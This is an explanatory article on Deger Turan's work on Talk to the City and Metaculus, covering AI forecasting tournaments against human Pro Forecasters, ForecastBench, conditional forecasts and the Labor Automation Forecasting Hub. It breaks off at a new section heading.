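# Deger Turan on forecasting, AI for epistemics and gradual disempowerment

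## Turan's path to Metaculus and the Talk to the City project

Deger Turan runs Metaculus, an online platform where people publish probabilities for future events. Before he took the post in April 2024, he led the AI Objectives Institute, a non-profit research lab. There he developed Talk to the City, a tool that uses a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) to summarise what large groups of people say. Both projects belong to AI for epistemics, the use of AI to help people and institutions form accurate beliefs and reason together. Turan and five others wrote "Gradual Disempowerment", a 2025 paper on how people could gradually lose influence as AI replaces them.

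Turan's interest in the subject began when he was a student at Stanford, where he worked on the roughly two million comments that the US communications regulator had received about net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Scaling Superforecasting*, a 2024 podcast interview, he recalls how hard it was to say how much consideration an agency owed each comment. Many were copied form letters, but a person who sends a form letter may well agree with it, unlike a bot. He found that even simple methods, which sorted texts by their vocabulary, gave officials a good deal of new information. He also came away with a lasting dislike of fixed-choice surveys, because people who are asked whether a road should run from A to B or from A to C cannot reply that the town needs a bridge.

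Turan then founded Cerebra Technologies. According to *Vehbi Deger Turan*, a short biography from the Federation of American Scientists, the company forecast shifts in public opinion and consumer demand across a population of 300 million for governments, hedge funds and retailers. The founder of the AI Objectives Institute, the privacy and technology expert Peter Eckersley, had been Turan's mentor. Eckersley died in September 2022, and Turan then signed on to lead the Institute, as IAPP (2023), a privacy professionals' association, noted. *Vehbi Deger Turan (Metaculus)*, his mentor page at MATS, an AI safety research programme, lists him as president of the Institute and chief executive of Metaculus.

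### What Metaculus is

Metaculus users answer yes/no questions with a probability, and questions about a date or quantity with a probability distribution. The site combines each user's latest forecast on a question into a community prediction, giving more weight to recent forecasts. For yes/no questions, the community prediction is the weighted median, the value with half the weight on either side, so a few extreme answers barely change it.

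Turan does not call Metaculus a prediction market. In a market, people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the forecast. A trader who thinks an event has a 60% chance, and sees a price of 60%, has no reason to trade, so the market has no record that someone checked the price and agreed with it. Metaculus instead scores each forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Someone who believes the chance is *p* and reports *q* has an expected score of *p* log *q* + (1 − *p*) log (1 − *q*), which is highest when *q* equals *p*. Forecasters therefore get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, even when they agree with the crowd.

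Turan believes these incentives have made Metaculus more accurate than its rivals, though the incentives alone can't prove this. He also points out a weakness in the argument, since a user who copies the community prediction will do quite well in a tournament without adding any information.

Metaculus hires people with strong forecasting records as Pro Forecasters and pays them to forecast and explain their reasoning, often on private questions for clients such as federal agencies and hedge funds. The explanations matter as much as the numbers. Turan told The Cognitive Revolution that he showed someone who had worked with Taiwan's government a forecast about a threat to the island's electricity grid. The probability had jumped, but nobody had yet written a comment explaining why, and the person told him the number was unusable without a reason.

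That exchange is central to what Turan calls epistemic security, a society's ability to reach well-founded beliefs about the future that people can inspect and act on. Accurate forecasts alone would not be enough to achieve this. He fears a world in which AI forecasters trade arguments that carry more authority than anything a person can check, much as legal language forces most people to defer to lawyers. His decision to open the platform's code fits this concern for scrutiny. In announcing it, Turan (2024) argued that public tools need the trust and participation of their users.

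### How Talk to the City works

Talk to the City came earlier and addresses a different problem, which is how to learn in detail what many people think. Opinion polls reach many people but only with narrow questions, while focus groups get detailed answers from a handful. Collecting detailed answers from many people is difficult because someone has to read them all. In *How Can AI Be Used to Inform Policymaking?*, Turan and McKenzie (2024) propose using a language model to do the reading, and describe the process they used, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-4.

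An organiser asks an open question and collects answers as text, audio or video, with another program transcribing the recordings. The model reads all the answers and draws up a list of topics and subtopics. It then extracts the main claims from each response and files each claim under a subtopic, together with the words it came from. Next it merges the claims within each subtopic that mean the same thing. Finally, the software sorts the topics by number of claims and produces an interactive report, in which a reader can click from a topic to a claim and then to the original sentence or video clip.

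According to the AI Objectives Institute's *Process Card* (2024), a technical summary of the tool, a report on about a hundred paragraph-long answers usually cost less than $10. Organisers can rewrite the instructions to the model, for instance to set the number of topics or merge claims more aggressively. The model also generates possible cruxes, which are points of disagreement that would change the minds of those who disagree if they were settled.

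Turan most wants people to respond to the summary. His example is a union concerned with veterans' health that had only 20 days to agree on a policy and put it to the government. With so little time, members would normally have left the decision to their elected leaders. Instead, the union's new president, Mark Smith, sent them an open-ended question, which they could answer in English, Spanish or Tagalog. Turan says that perhaps 200 answers arrived in the first round, and that the tool grouped them into four viewpoints within 24 hours. The union could then send these viewpoints to all members, who could say the next day if they disliked a position or thought it lacked something.

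This appealing story rests on Turan's word. He does not say how many members answered the second round, whether they felt the four viewpoints represented them, or what the union ultimately proposed. In June 2024, Turan and McKenzie still listed labour unions as a case they planned to explore. The *Process Card*, from May 2024, lists the lack of feedback loops among participants as a limitation of the design, which suggests that the back-and-forth depended more on the organisers than on the software.

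### What the trials measured

The best evidence comes from a much smaller project, in which the Institute and Silent Cry, a charity for formerly incarcerated people and their families, recorded about eight hours of interviews with 12 people in Michigan in the summer of 2023. The model extracted 529 claims, and each participant checked the claims attributed to them. They flagged 26, or 4.91%. Seven of these were faulty summaries, four were filed under the wrong topic, and the other 15 were duplicates or claims that people wanted removed for other reasons. Six participants flagged nothing, while one flagged five of 37 claims. Turan and McKenzie report that the model invented no claims.

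These are good numbers for a 2023 system, but they cover only what the model wrote down. Nobody counted its omissions, at least one of which was striking. A participant described leaving prison, failing to find housing, and moving into an abandoned house because it felt safer than the street. She repaired it over the years, and the owner eventually signed it over to her. No version of the report included this story among its quotations on housing. The reports kept the general claim that people need better access to housing, which is true but was already known.

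The Taiwan work was larger, but the evidence from it is weaker because it consists of a few users' favourable opinions, collected by people with a stake in the project. More than 400 people took part in five workshops on AI in 2023, and the organisers gathered over 2,000 opinions. Talk to the City found themes that spanned the workshops' official subjects, such as the effect of AI on culture. Staff from the Institute and Taiwan's digital ministry then interviewed several users, who said the report gave them more context than earlier tools had.

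Turan and McKenzie acknowledge errors there. One participant had asked whether smart wheelchairs would reduce patients' trips to hospital, and another whether technology would reduce the number of people who accompany them. The model combined the two into a claim that caregivers might visit the hospital less often, which neither participant had said. An organiser can avoid some of these mergers by allowing more topics, but few people will finish the resulting report. According to the *Process Card*, up to 10% of the extracted opinions in the Institute's early reports were redundant or in the wrong place.

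Taiwan also offers the clearest comparison between Talk to the City and Polis, an open-source tool in which participants write short statements and vote on each other's. Software then groups people by their voting patterns. Taiwan used Polis in its well-known consultation on Uber. Turan calls Polis probably the greatest influence on his thinking, but complains that tweet-sized statements leave out people's reasons. In *Conversation with AI Objectives Institute*, a transcript from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs of a meeting with Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, he adds that Polis's results are heavily path dependent, with early statements shaping the outcome and later ones attracting little data.

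Polis has the advantage that when it shows 80% of a group agreeing with a sentence, people voted for that sentence. Talk to the City can show how many people raised a subject, but without votes, a model has to infer who agrees with whom. Turan conceded this to Tang, saying that AI-made substitutes for measured consensus compromise the human input. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) lists both tools as ways to ease the trade-off between the size of a discussion and its depth, and calls AI a partial solution. Using both together seems sensible, and Taiwan has done so by feeding Polis data into Talk to the City.

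### The consensus illusion

Turan thinks it is usually a mistake to use a tool that summarises a crowd's views to look for what the crowd agrees on, and he calls this mistake the "consensus illusion". In one civic dataset, nearly everyone wanted more bike lanes. But when someone asked the model which street should get one, the response was that no particular street was part of the agreement, and that people did not want any particular street made narrower. The consensus was real but useless, because any bike lane has to go on a particular street.

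Turan's explanation is that agreement brings power, so people who want influence have a reason to give up precision and unite behind the statement that offends the fewest people. Such a statement can also hide a disagreement about facts. For example, one person may support policy A because they expect it to lead to B, while another supports it assuming B will never happen, so their alliance lasts only until B comes up.

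Turan would rather have a model state the opposing views faithfully and search for the cruxes between them. If two people disagree about A, but both would change their minds if they learned some further fact, they already agree on how the world works and only need that fact. Turan tried a version of this in Michigan, where he connected participants who disagreed, and he told Tang that it had gone very well. Tang shared this goal and said that without the ability to find cruxes, the tool would be "just a glorified focus group".

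Turan had in mind a contrast with a 2022 Google DeepMind paper by Bakker and colleagues on training language models to find agreement among people with diverse preferences. He admires the paper, and Talk to the City borrowed some of its techniques. DeepMind's later results pose a stronger challenge to his view. In October 2024, after his interview, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues published *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* in *Science*. Their system collects written opinions from a small group, drafts several joint statements, predicts how each member would rank them, and picks the one with the broadest support. It then revises that statement in response to members' criticism. In experiments with 5,734 participants, people preferred these statements to ones written by human mediators and rated them clearer and less biased. Group members' views also tended to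 converge, and the successful statements included dissenting views while respecting the majority position.

This weakens one part of Turan's case, since seeking agreement does not have to silence the minority, at least when the minority can respond to the draft. The 2022 paper also supports this. When the researchers built a statement from only some members' opinions without telling them, those left out were more likely to reject it. But the bike-lane objection still holds. A system that selects for endorsement will favour statements like "more bike lanes", which people readily endorse, and none of these measurements shows whether a statement helps anyone decide which street should get one.

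Turan's alternative also has a weakness, because a model can only set out opposing views that it notices. It may leave an unusual opinion off the topic list, or lose it by merging it with a more common one, as happened with the two hospital questions. Turan and McKenzie also worry that training models to be less offensive could skew how they describe views that are unpopular or widely considered immoral. Links to the original words help readers check the claims in a report, but not find missing ones. The Michigan check, in which people reviewed their own claims, is the best safeguard the Institute tried. It would work better if participants also had to say what was missing, but it becomes laborious well before a group reaches the size of a city.

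### From what people want to what will happen

Turan's broader proposal divides decision-making among those best placed to do each part. The public says what outcomes it wants, policymakers propose possible actions, and experts estimate what each action would lead to. He described an early version to Tang, using himself as an example. He said he would have no idea what could be done about AI and biosecurity, but could give a robust answer about which outcomes he would prefer. He argued that democracies maintain an illusion that everyone contributes equally to every part of every issue.

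The division isn't clear-cut. If only policymakers supply the options, the public can again only choose between two roads, and Turan insists that people must be able to ask for the bridge. Tang doubted the first part because, in Tang's view, individuals have no preferences in isolation and want different things in the different groups they belong to. A union president can also ignore four well-described viewpoints as easily as one, and Yen-Lin Huang, who was at the same meeting, observed that the people with power decide, whatever tool is used.

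Still, the scheme explains Turan's change of job. Talk to the City served the first part, and he had come to think it worked well enough to show what was missing from the third. Someone could know exactly what a city wants and still not know whether a given policy would achieve it. He concluded that someone had to estimate the consequences, and that combining the judgement of many forecasters, working with experts in the field, was a promising way to do it.

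Such estimates take a lot of human attention. The interviewer, Nathan Labenz, pointed out that fewer than 1,500 people had registered forecasts on Metaculus's much-cited questions about when advanced AI would arrive, and a city choosing a housing policy might need answers to dozens of questions that interest almost nobody else. Turan agreed that attention was the limiting factor, and one of the remedies he was already testing was to let AI systems forecast too.

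## Metaculus's tournaments for AI forecasters

Metaculus held its first tournament for AI forecasters in the third quarter of 2024, a few months after Turan took over. It called the series the AI Forecasting Benchmark until February 2026, when Turan announced a new name, FutureEval. Developers enter bots that research questions and submit probabilities without human involvement, a rule that Metaculus trusted them to follow in 2024. Every question concerns something that has not happened yet, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver next quarter, so a model can't have seen the answer in its training data, as it may have with an ordinary test.

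In the spring 2026 season, which ran from January to April, Metaculus released a new question every two hours, day and night, and gave the bots 90 minutes to answer it. Some questions asked for a yes/no probability, such as whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by 15 March. Others asked for a probability distribution over a number, such as the average US petrol price in April, or for probabilities across several options. In total, 297 questions counted towards the results. Outside developers entered 111 bots and competed for $50,000, and Metaculus added several dozen bots of its own.

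Ten of Metaculus's Pro Forecasters answered a random third of the questions. They had three days for each one and could read and discuss each other's forecasts, which Metaculus hid from the bots. After the forecasts were made, Metaculus combined those of all ten Pros into a human team and those of ten bots into a bot team. It chose the bots with the highest total scores on the questions the Pros had not answered, so a bot could not make the team by being lucky on the questions both groups answered. On yes/no questions, a team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

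The Pros had more time than the bots and could talk to each other, but the bots answered in the last 90 minutes before a question closed, when more recent news was available.

Metaculus also keeps a leaderboard of AI models, running every major model on the same simple prompt. A program searches for news and passes it to the model. Before giving a probability, the model has to write down how much time is left, what happens if nothing changes, and one scenario for each answer. The leaderboard compares only the models, while the tournaments also reward what developers build around them, so a model's place on the leaderboard tends to understate how well a specialist can get that model to forecast.

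### How the scoring works

Metaculus compares the two teams with a head-to-head score. If the bots give an event probability *b* and the Pros give it *p*, the bots score 100 × ln(*b*/*p*) when the event happens and 100 × ln((1 − *b*)/(1 − *p*)) when it does not. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros were more accurate.

Suppose the bots forecast 70% and the Pros forecast 80%. If the event happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.7/0.8), or about −13. If it doesn't, they score 100 × ln(0.3/0.2), or about +41. If the right probability is 80%, the bots lose about 2.6 points per question on average. If it is 75%, the teams come out almost level.

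Metaculus ranks individuals by their peer score, which similarly compares one forecaster with everyone else on the question. The tournaments base this score on the forecasts in place when the question closes.

Forecasters score higher on numeric questions when they place more probability close to the true value. When the answer had to be a whole number, some developers had their bots put all the probability on whole numbers, producing a distribution with narrow spikes. This raised the bots' scores without any better knowledge of the future, and the Pros could not easily do the same because they had to draw their distributions on a screen. Metaculus now converts such questions to a different format when it finds them.

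### Six comparisons with the Pros

Metaculus has compared the teams in six seasons. The latest figures come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which gives a p-value for the summer score. The interval in the table is calculated from that p-value.

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval | Clear win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | No |
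| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −6.5 to 6 | No |

A score of −11.3 on yes/no questions means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 89% as high as the Pros did. The samples are small. In the last quarter of 2024, the Pros answered 122 of the 402 questions, and Metaculus used a bot "team" with one member. The comparison for the second quarter of 2025 used 93 questions, and the one for spring 2026 used 99.

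In the table, bots appear to fall further behind for a year and then catch up almost at once, partly because the questions changed. The 2024 tournaments had only yes/no questions. Metaculus added numeric and multiple-choice questions in 2025, when bots were especially bad at them. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots scored −32.9 on multiple-choice questions, −23.2 on numeric questions and −14.8 on yes/no questions. By spring 2026 those scores had risen to −5.0, +3.5 and −2.5.

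On yes/no questions alone, the bots scored −11.3 and −8.9 in 2024, −14.8 in mid-2025 and −2.5 in spring 2026. The final improvement is still large, but the decline before it looks much smaller and could easily be noise. There is no human comparison for the second half of 2025, so it's unclear whether the bots improved suddenly or steadily.

*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), published in September, reports the spring result. The Pros had the better average, but their lead of 1.25 points is small next to the variation from one question to the next. The interval includes zero, but this does not establish a tie, because the interval also includes a Pro lead of almost five points and a bot lead of more than two. The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger. As in the 70% and 80% example, a team that is usually a little more confident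 will often win by a little and sometimes lose by a lot.

Nine of the ten Pros also outranked every bot on Metaculus's combined leaderboard. The teams still nearly drew, probably in part because combining forecasts helped the bots more than the Pros. The best bot alone scored −4.5 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored about −2. The Pros had read each other's forecasts and comments, so their individual scores already included some of the benefit of teamwork. The ranking also used total scores, which put bots that missed questions at a disadvantage. One bot averaged 23.2 points, enough to match the better Pros, but answered only 71 of the 99 questions and came fifteenth.

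By summer, the gap between individual Pros and bots had also narrowed. Wilson found that four Pros beat every bot and that Pros held six of the top ten places.

### What makes a bot accurate

Turan said in 2024 that simple bots would place high, and for about a year they did. Metaculus's own bots, which do little more than search for news and run the standard prompt, came fourth in the first tournament, sixth in the second, first in the third and second in the fourth. In autumn 2025 the best bot on the standard setup came 14th of 134. In spring 2026 the best one on that setup came 18th of 173, and for the first time no Metaculus bot of any kind made the top ten.

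Metaculus takes this as a sign that developers have become better at scaffolding, the research tools and checks they build around a model. After the autumn 2025 season, Metaculus surveyed 39 developers and concluded that scaffolding makes a much larger difference once everyone uses the best models. That is plausible, but newer models may also explain some of the gap in spring. Outside developers could switch to a newer model during the season, and the in-house bots could not. Metaculus's best bot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, while nine of the ten best-placed outside developers who answered the spring survey used GPT-5.4.

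Metaculus's clearest evidence on what improves AI forecasts comes from its in-house bots, because it can change one thing at a time. It ran eight models at a standard setting and again with longer reasoning, and all eight did better with longer reasoning. GPT-5.1, for example, averaged 11.3 points with it and 4.6 without. All the pairs answered the same questions, however, so they are not eight independent tests. Changing the search provider made no difference that Metaculus could distinguish from noise.

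Evidence from the outside developers is much weaker. Metaculus tested 33 features in its spring survey, and none had a statistically significant link with accuracy after correction for the number of tests. Using GPT-5.4 had the strongest correlation, at 0.42. The winning bot, GreeneiBot2, ran several searches in parallel and took screenshots of the web pages that would settle each question, but Metaculus does not claim this explains the win. Large budgets do not seem essential, as hobbyists built seven of the top ten bots.

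Turan told The Cognitive Revolution in 2024 that he was satisfied that the wisdom of the crowd works for both people and bots. In the tournaments, a few good bots together beat the best one alone, but performance started to fall when Metaculus added more than about ten. In summer 2026, the top ten scored −0.26 against the Pros, while a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Weaker forecasters do less harm to Metaculus's human crowd, whose community prediction has ranked in the site's top ten over every two-year period since 2016. Many of the bots run on the same few models, so they may share mistakes that averaging can't remove.

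Turan also said in 2024 that bots gave incoherent answers to linked questions. A bot might, for instance, put the chance of a ceasefire by June at 30% and the chance of one by December at 20%. Head-to-head scores treat each question separately, so the bots' progress on them doesn't show that they have overcome this problem. The closest evidence concerns conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else happens first. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute found in about late 2025 that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Experts told Alexander that the systems were still worse at them in November 2026 than the best humans.

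His third claim was that humans working with bots would beat either alone. The tournaments cannot test this, because they keep the two apart. In spring, the Pros won more often but the bots won by larger margins, which suggests that they make different mistakes and gives some reason to expect the claim to hold. The two sides may already be less separate than the tournaments assume, since Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, says that top human forecasters now use AI to find information. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) leaves open how much human supervision the bots still need. A good test would give one group of Pros the bots' forecasts and withhold them from another.

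### The Metaculus Cup and ForecastBench

People and bots compete against each other in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament of about fifty questions that is open to everyone. Humans took the first two places in spring 2026, and Preseen's bot came third. The summer Cup was still under way on 20 August, when a bot called laertes led with 661 points, a human was second with 621, and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville has a stake in the matter because he works for Preseen, but he describes these as closer to exhibition results than to strict head-to-head contests. The autumn Cup runs until 1 January 2027.

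Cup rankings can overstate a bot's skill because many people enter but answer only a few questions. In the spring Cup, Metaculus's best plain bot ranked 33rd among 1,130 people, in the top 3%. It also ranked 33rd among the 54 people who had forecast on more than three quarters of the questions, which put it in the lower half of that group.

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, offers a check from outside Metaculus by comparing AI systems with superforecasters, people whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues identified as unusually accurate. Half its questions come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, and software generates the rest from sources such as economic statistics and share prices. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were no longer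 statistically distinguishable from the superforecasters. The best, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first AI system to rank above them on the questions from platforms and markets.

*AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) gives the autumn scores on a scale where a perfect forecaster gets 100 and someone who always says 50% gets 50. Superforecasters scored 68.9, the best AI 68.8, and ordinary people 62.8. Harford points out that all three are much closer to guessing than to perfection.

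This agrees with Metaculus's results, but the comparison with humans is weak because the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024 on different questions. The Institute has to adjust statistically for how hard each set was. It acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, has a commercial reason to object, but some of its objections are sound. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that the 2024 superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated, although discussion and updating are central to how they normally work. Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy the market prices they can see. A system that does this may score very well without providing any new information. The Institute had itself found a correlation of 0.994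 between one model's forecasts and the prices shown to it.

FutureEval avoids the first problem, since its Pros answer the same questions as the bots in the same season and can discuss them. It only partly avoids the second, because bots can't see the Pros' forecasts but can look up a prediction market if one covers the same event. Good Judgment also cited Metaculus's finding that Pros had won every comparison "by a large margin", which was true until the spring results came out.

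### Is there a human ceiling?

Bots may have roughly caught up with the best human forecasters, but the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predicted that they will not pull meaningfully ahead, at least in forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They think most of the remaining error in such forecasts is irreducible because the events are partly random, and that trained people are already close to the limit of accuracy. In chess, by contrast, human limitations hurt players' performance a great deal. Their prediction applies especially to teams of people and to people with simple automated tools.

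In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, published in his newsletter Astral Codex Ten in July 2026, Scott Alexander extrapolates from Metaculus's leaderboard of models on the fixed prompt, where scores had been rising by about 0.9 points a month. He adds nine months of progress to account for scaffolding, based on a Metaculus estimate that was about nine months old. This puts the best bots at around 31 points, compared with 36 for the Pros, and he projects parity in about six months and a clear AI lead by mid-2027. Alexander admits that he has found no decisive refutation of Kapoor and Narayanan's argument, and treats the next year or two as the test.

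By November, Alexander was writing that AI forecasters "equal or beat" top humans on ordinary questions. The evidence fits "equal" well, but "beat" is harder to support from FutureEval, where the Pros were still slightly ahead in the results Wilson published in December.

Both sides of the dispute expect bots to match human forecasters, so parity won't settle it. If people are near the limit, bots should level off once they reach the human level; otherwise they should pass it without slowing down. The bot team gained one point between spring and summer 2026, compared with the 3.6 or so expected in a four-month season on Alexander's trend. This is weak evidence of a plateau, because the p-value of 0.784 that Wilson gives for the change implies a standard error of roughly 3.6 points, which makes the result consistent with both steady progress and no progress. A full year on the trend would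 add about 11 points, which the tournaments should be able to detect.

The main question is how much of the Pros' remaining error comes from chance and how much from a lack of time. De Neufville thinks time matters a lot. He says a model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. Preseen's bot read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one Cup question. De Neufville has come to believe that people often use judgement in place of analysis that would take too long. If so, some error that looks irreducible comes from documents that forecasters didn't have time to read. But a person can also use an AI model to do that reading, and Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction allows for human teams with simple tools.

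An overall lead for the bots would not be enough to refute them either, because bots could pull ahead on questions such as petrol prices without disproving the prediction about geopolitics. FutureEval mixes elections and wars with petrol prices, temperatures and company results, and in spring the bots led only on numeric questions. Alexander himself guessed in July that bots were very slightly better in finance and humans very slightly better at everything else.

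## Making forecasts useful for decisions

Turan told The Cognitive Revolution in 2024 that even if bots beat every human forecaster, that would not by itself make the world better. He said forecasts were already very accurate, but most governments and companies still didn't use them routinely. He concluded that usefulness is a separate problem from accuracy. A forecast helps when it bears on a choice someone can make, and Turan thinks forecasters have mostly written questions without any particular person's choices in mind.

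Turan likes to quote a Metaculus user in Ukraine who moved from Kyiv to Lviv on 13 February 2022, eleven days before the Russian invasion, and gave the site's forecasts all the credit. That user had one decision to make, and it depended almost entirely on one event. A city with an extra $5 million to spend on homelessness faces a harder decision. Turan asks whether it should build two more houses or spend the money on lobbying, and even an accurate forecast of next year's homeless count won't help the city choose.

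His diagnosis may overestimate how much decision-makers want forecasts. *The Rationale-Shaped Hole at the Heart of Forecasting*, an essay on why people ignore crowd forecasts, cites a paper in the journal *Intelligence and National Security* that blames decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities. If that is right, better questions will help only those who already want an answer. For example, a minister who has promised a programme has little to gain from a published forecast that gives it a 30% chance of working.

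### Turan's remedies

The most direct remedy Turan proposed in 2024 was to ask forecasters conditional questions about the choice itself. They estimate how many people will be homeless if the city builds the houses and how many if it doesn't. A large difference suggests that the choice matters. Metaculus already had a tool for this when he arrived. In an early example from Metaculus (2023), forecasters put the chance of a decline at Alphabet, Google's parent company, at 56% if Microsoft's search engine Bing reached a 5% market share and 44% if it did not. In 2024 the site also published forecasts of Russian territorial gains in Ukraine depending on which candidate won the US presidential election.

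Some concerns, such as readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, are too vague for any single question. An index breaks such a concern into several precise questions. *Announcing Indexes* (Hickman, 2025) describes a workshop where participants imagined that AGI would arrive in 2030 and proposed questions they would ask an oracle about the world just before then. Each participant then divided ten points among the proposed questions. Eight questions remained, including whether there would be a public list of AI safety incidents. The index is an average of the forecasts on these questions, weighted by their points, on a scale from −100 to 100.

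An index shows at a glance whether forecasters are becoming more hopeful, but it can stay flat while one important forecast rises and another falls. The weights are opinions too, and Hickman hoped readers would dispute them. By mid-2026 Metaculus had three indexes, on AGI readiness, the spread of AI through society and threats to US democracy.

Turan also wanted small versions of Metaculus, each devoted to one goal, such as reducing homelessness in San Francisco. Every question would relate to that goal, so the organisers could see which answers would most change their plans. Metaculus has since built Communities, which are run by volunteers and centred on a theme, an organisation or a person. In a progress report, Metaculus (2025) counted 40, many of them for groups such as college courses and newsletters. They are less focused on a single goal than the versions Turan described.

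For goals that take decades, he suggested short-term proxies. Forecasters would predict both how the proxy will move and whether it is a good guide to the distant outcome.

Turan's last remedy was to publish the reasoning behind forecasts. The Taiwanese official who found a forecast unusable without it had seen the estimated chance of a Chinese threat to the electricity grid rise from 30% to 40%. If a military exercise had caused the rise, the official might want to talk to the defence ministry. If the cause was a newly discovered weakness in the grid, the official might want to talk to the engineers instead. If a few gloomy forecasters had just joined the question, the official should do nothing. Metaculus now requires its Pros to give written reasons on some public projects, and it also publishes AI summaries of users' comments.

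### Two problems with conditional questions

A difference between two conditional forecasts does not show that the decision causes it. In the Bing example, a run of bad Google products could both send users to Bing and hurt Alphabet, even if Bing's growth did Alphabet no further harm.

The error can be large enough to reverse the advice. Suppose a severe slump and a mild one are equally likely, and a government will launch a retraining programme 80% of the time in a severe slump and 20% of the time in a mild one. Without the programme, the chance of high unemployment is 60% in a severe slump and 10% in a mild one, and the programme cuts each by five percentage points. A perfect forecaster would then put the chance of high unemployment at 45% if the government launches the programme and 20% if it doesn't. The programme helps in both kinds of slump, but the forecasts make it look harmful because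 a launch usually means the slump is severe.

Choosing at random would break this link, but few governments would do that. It is more practical to ask about the programme separately for severe and mild slumps. This only deals with the common causes that the question's author thinks of, and every added condition makes the question less likely to ever have an answer.

That makes the other difficulty worse. If a condition is never met, nobody can score the forecast, so a forecaster who gives a policy a 5% chance of adoption can expect a twentieth of the usual reward for the same research. Turan's example is a question about what would happen if San Francisco spent $70 million on public transport in a particular way, which he admits it probably won't do. His answer is to ask Pros such questions anyway and tell them that the forecast will help someone allocate money. That may well get them to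 do the research, but it can't show how well they did it, so the city would have to trust that people who are accurate on ordinary questions are accurate on these too.

### The Labor Automation Forecasting Hub

Metaculus applied several of these ideas to AI and jobs in the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub, which it launched in April 2026 with two philanthropic partners. The Hub gathers forecasts on 93 questions about American work, most of them about 2030 or 2035 and some about 2027. Turan presented it as a tool for policymakers, educators, employers and people planning careers.

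The table compares the first-round forecasts for 2035, which Metaculus published around the launch, with the forecasts on the dashboard of its *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* (2026) on 5 December. The December figure for each group of occupations is a simple average of the three medians.

| Forecast for 2035 | First round | 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total US employment, change from 2025 | −3% | −2.2% |
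| Three worst-hit occupations | −17.2% | −9.6% |
| Three least-hit occupations | +4.6% | +6.9% |
| Unemployment among new graduates | 12% | 10.5% |
| Average working week | 34 hours | 36.5 hours |
| Community college and trade school awards | +26% | +9.6% |

Graduate unemployment was about 6% at launch, so the first round of forecasts implied it would double. Metaculus called the worst-hit group the "most AI-exposed occupations", but its *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* defines the group as the three occupations with the worst employment forecasts. These are software developers, financial specialists and people who sell services. They do worst by definition, so the result is not evidence that a job's exposure to AI predicts its decline.

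Their forecast decline nearly halved in under eight months. A college that in April was preparing for 26% more trade certificates would now prepare for about 10% more and, like the Taiwanese official, would want to know why. The rationales highlighted on the Hub explain why forecasters expect AI to eliminate jobs, but not why they now expect it to eliminate fewer.

Higher wages may also mislead people who are choosing a career. On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Frazier and Turan (2026) discussed a "wage paradox" in which jobs disappear while pay rises. In December, forecasters expected 10% fewer software developers by 2035, with a median wage almost 10% higher. If companies stop hiring juniors, the median wage will rise even without raises.

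### Why the government projects growth

At the launch, Turan contrasted the Hub's forecast of a 3% decline in jobs with a government projection of about 3% growth, and said expectations about AI drove the six-point gap. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026), released in August, raised projected growth to 3.5%, with jobs increasing from 170.3 million in 2025 to 176.2 million in 2035. The Hub's forecast is now a 2.2% decline, which makes the gap 5.7 points.

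The two numbers are answers to different questions. The Bureau projects how many people will want to work and then assumes full employment in 2035, so mass unemployment cannot appear in its total. It also assumes that technology will progress at its historical pace, and warns that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if progress is much faster. It describes the projections as a scenario, not a forecast. The Bureau does account for AI in some occupations, such as office and administrative support, where it projects a loss of 752,100 jobs. But it projects 7.3% growth for computer and mathematical occupations as a group, so a student thinking about programming would draw very different conclusions from the two sources.

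The Hub's conditional questions give a rough idea of how much of the gap comes from AI. If AI stops improving on benchmarks, forecasters expect employment to grow by 0.7% by 2035. That is 2.9 percentage points above their main forecast but 2.8 points below the Bureau's projection, so further AI progress seems to account for about half of the gap. Existing AI systems would keep spreading through the economy even if progress stopped, which may explain some of the rest.

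This estimate has the same problem as the retraining example. A financial crash might stop progress and also destroy jobs, which would make AI look less harmful than it is. Different groups of forecasters also answered the two questions, with 61 answering the main one and 48 the one about stagnation. Metaculus plans to compare the answers of its Pros alone, which would fix the difference in forecasters but not the first problem.

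Accounting for AI does not necessarily mean forecasting fewer jobs. Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate in the McKinsey report *Workforce in motion* that the US could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces, although about 11 million workers may have to change occupations.

### What economists expect

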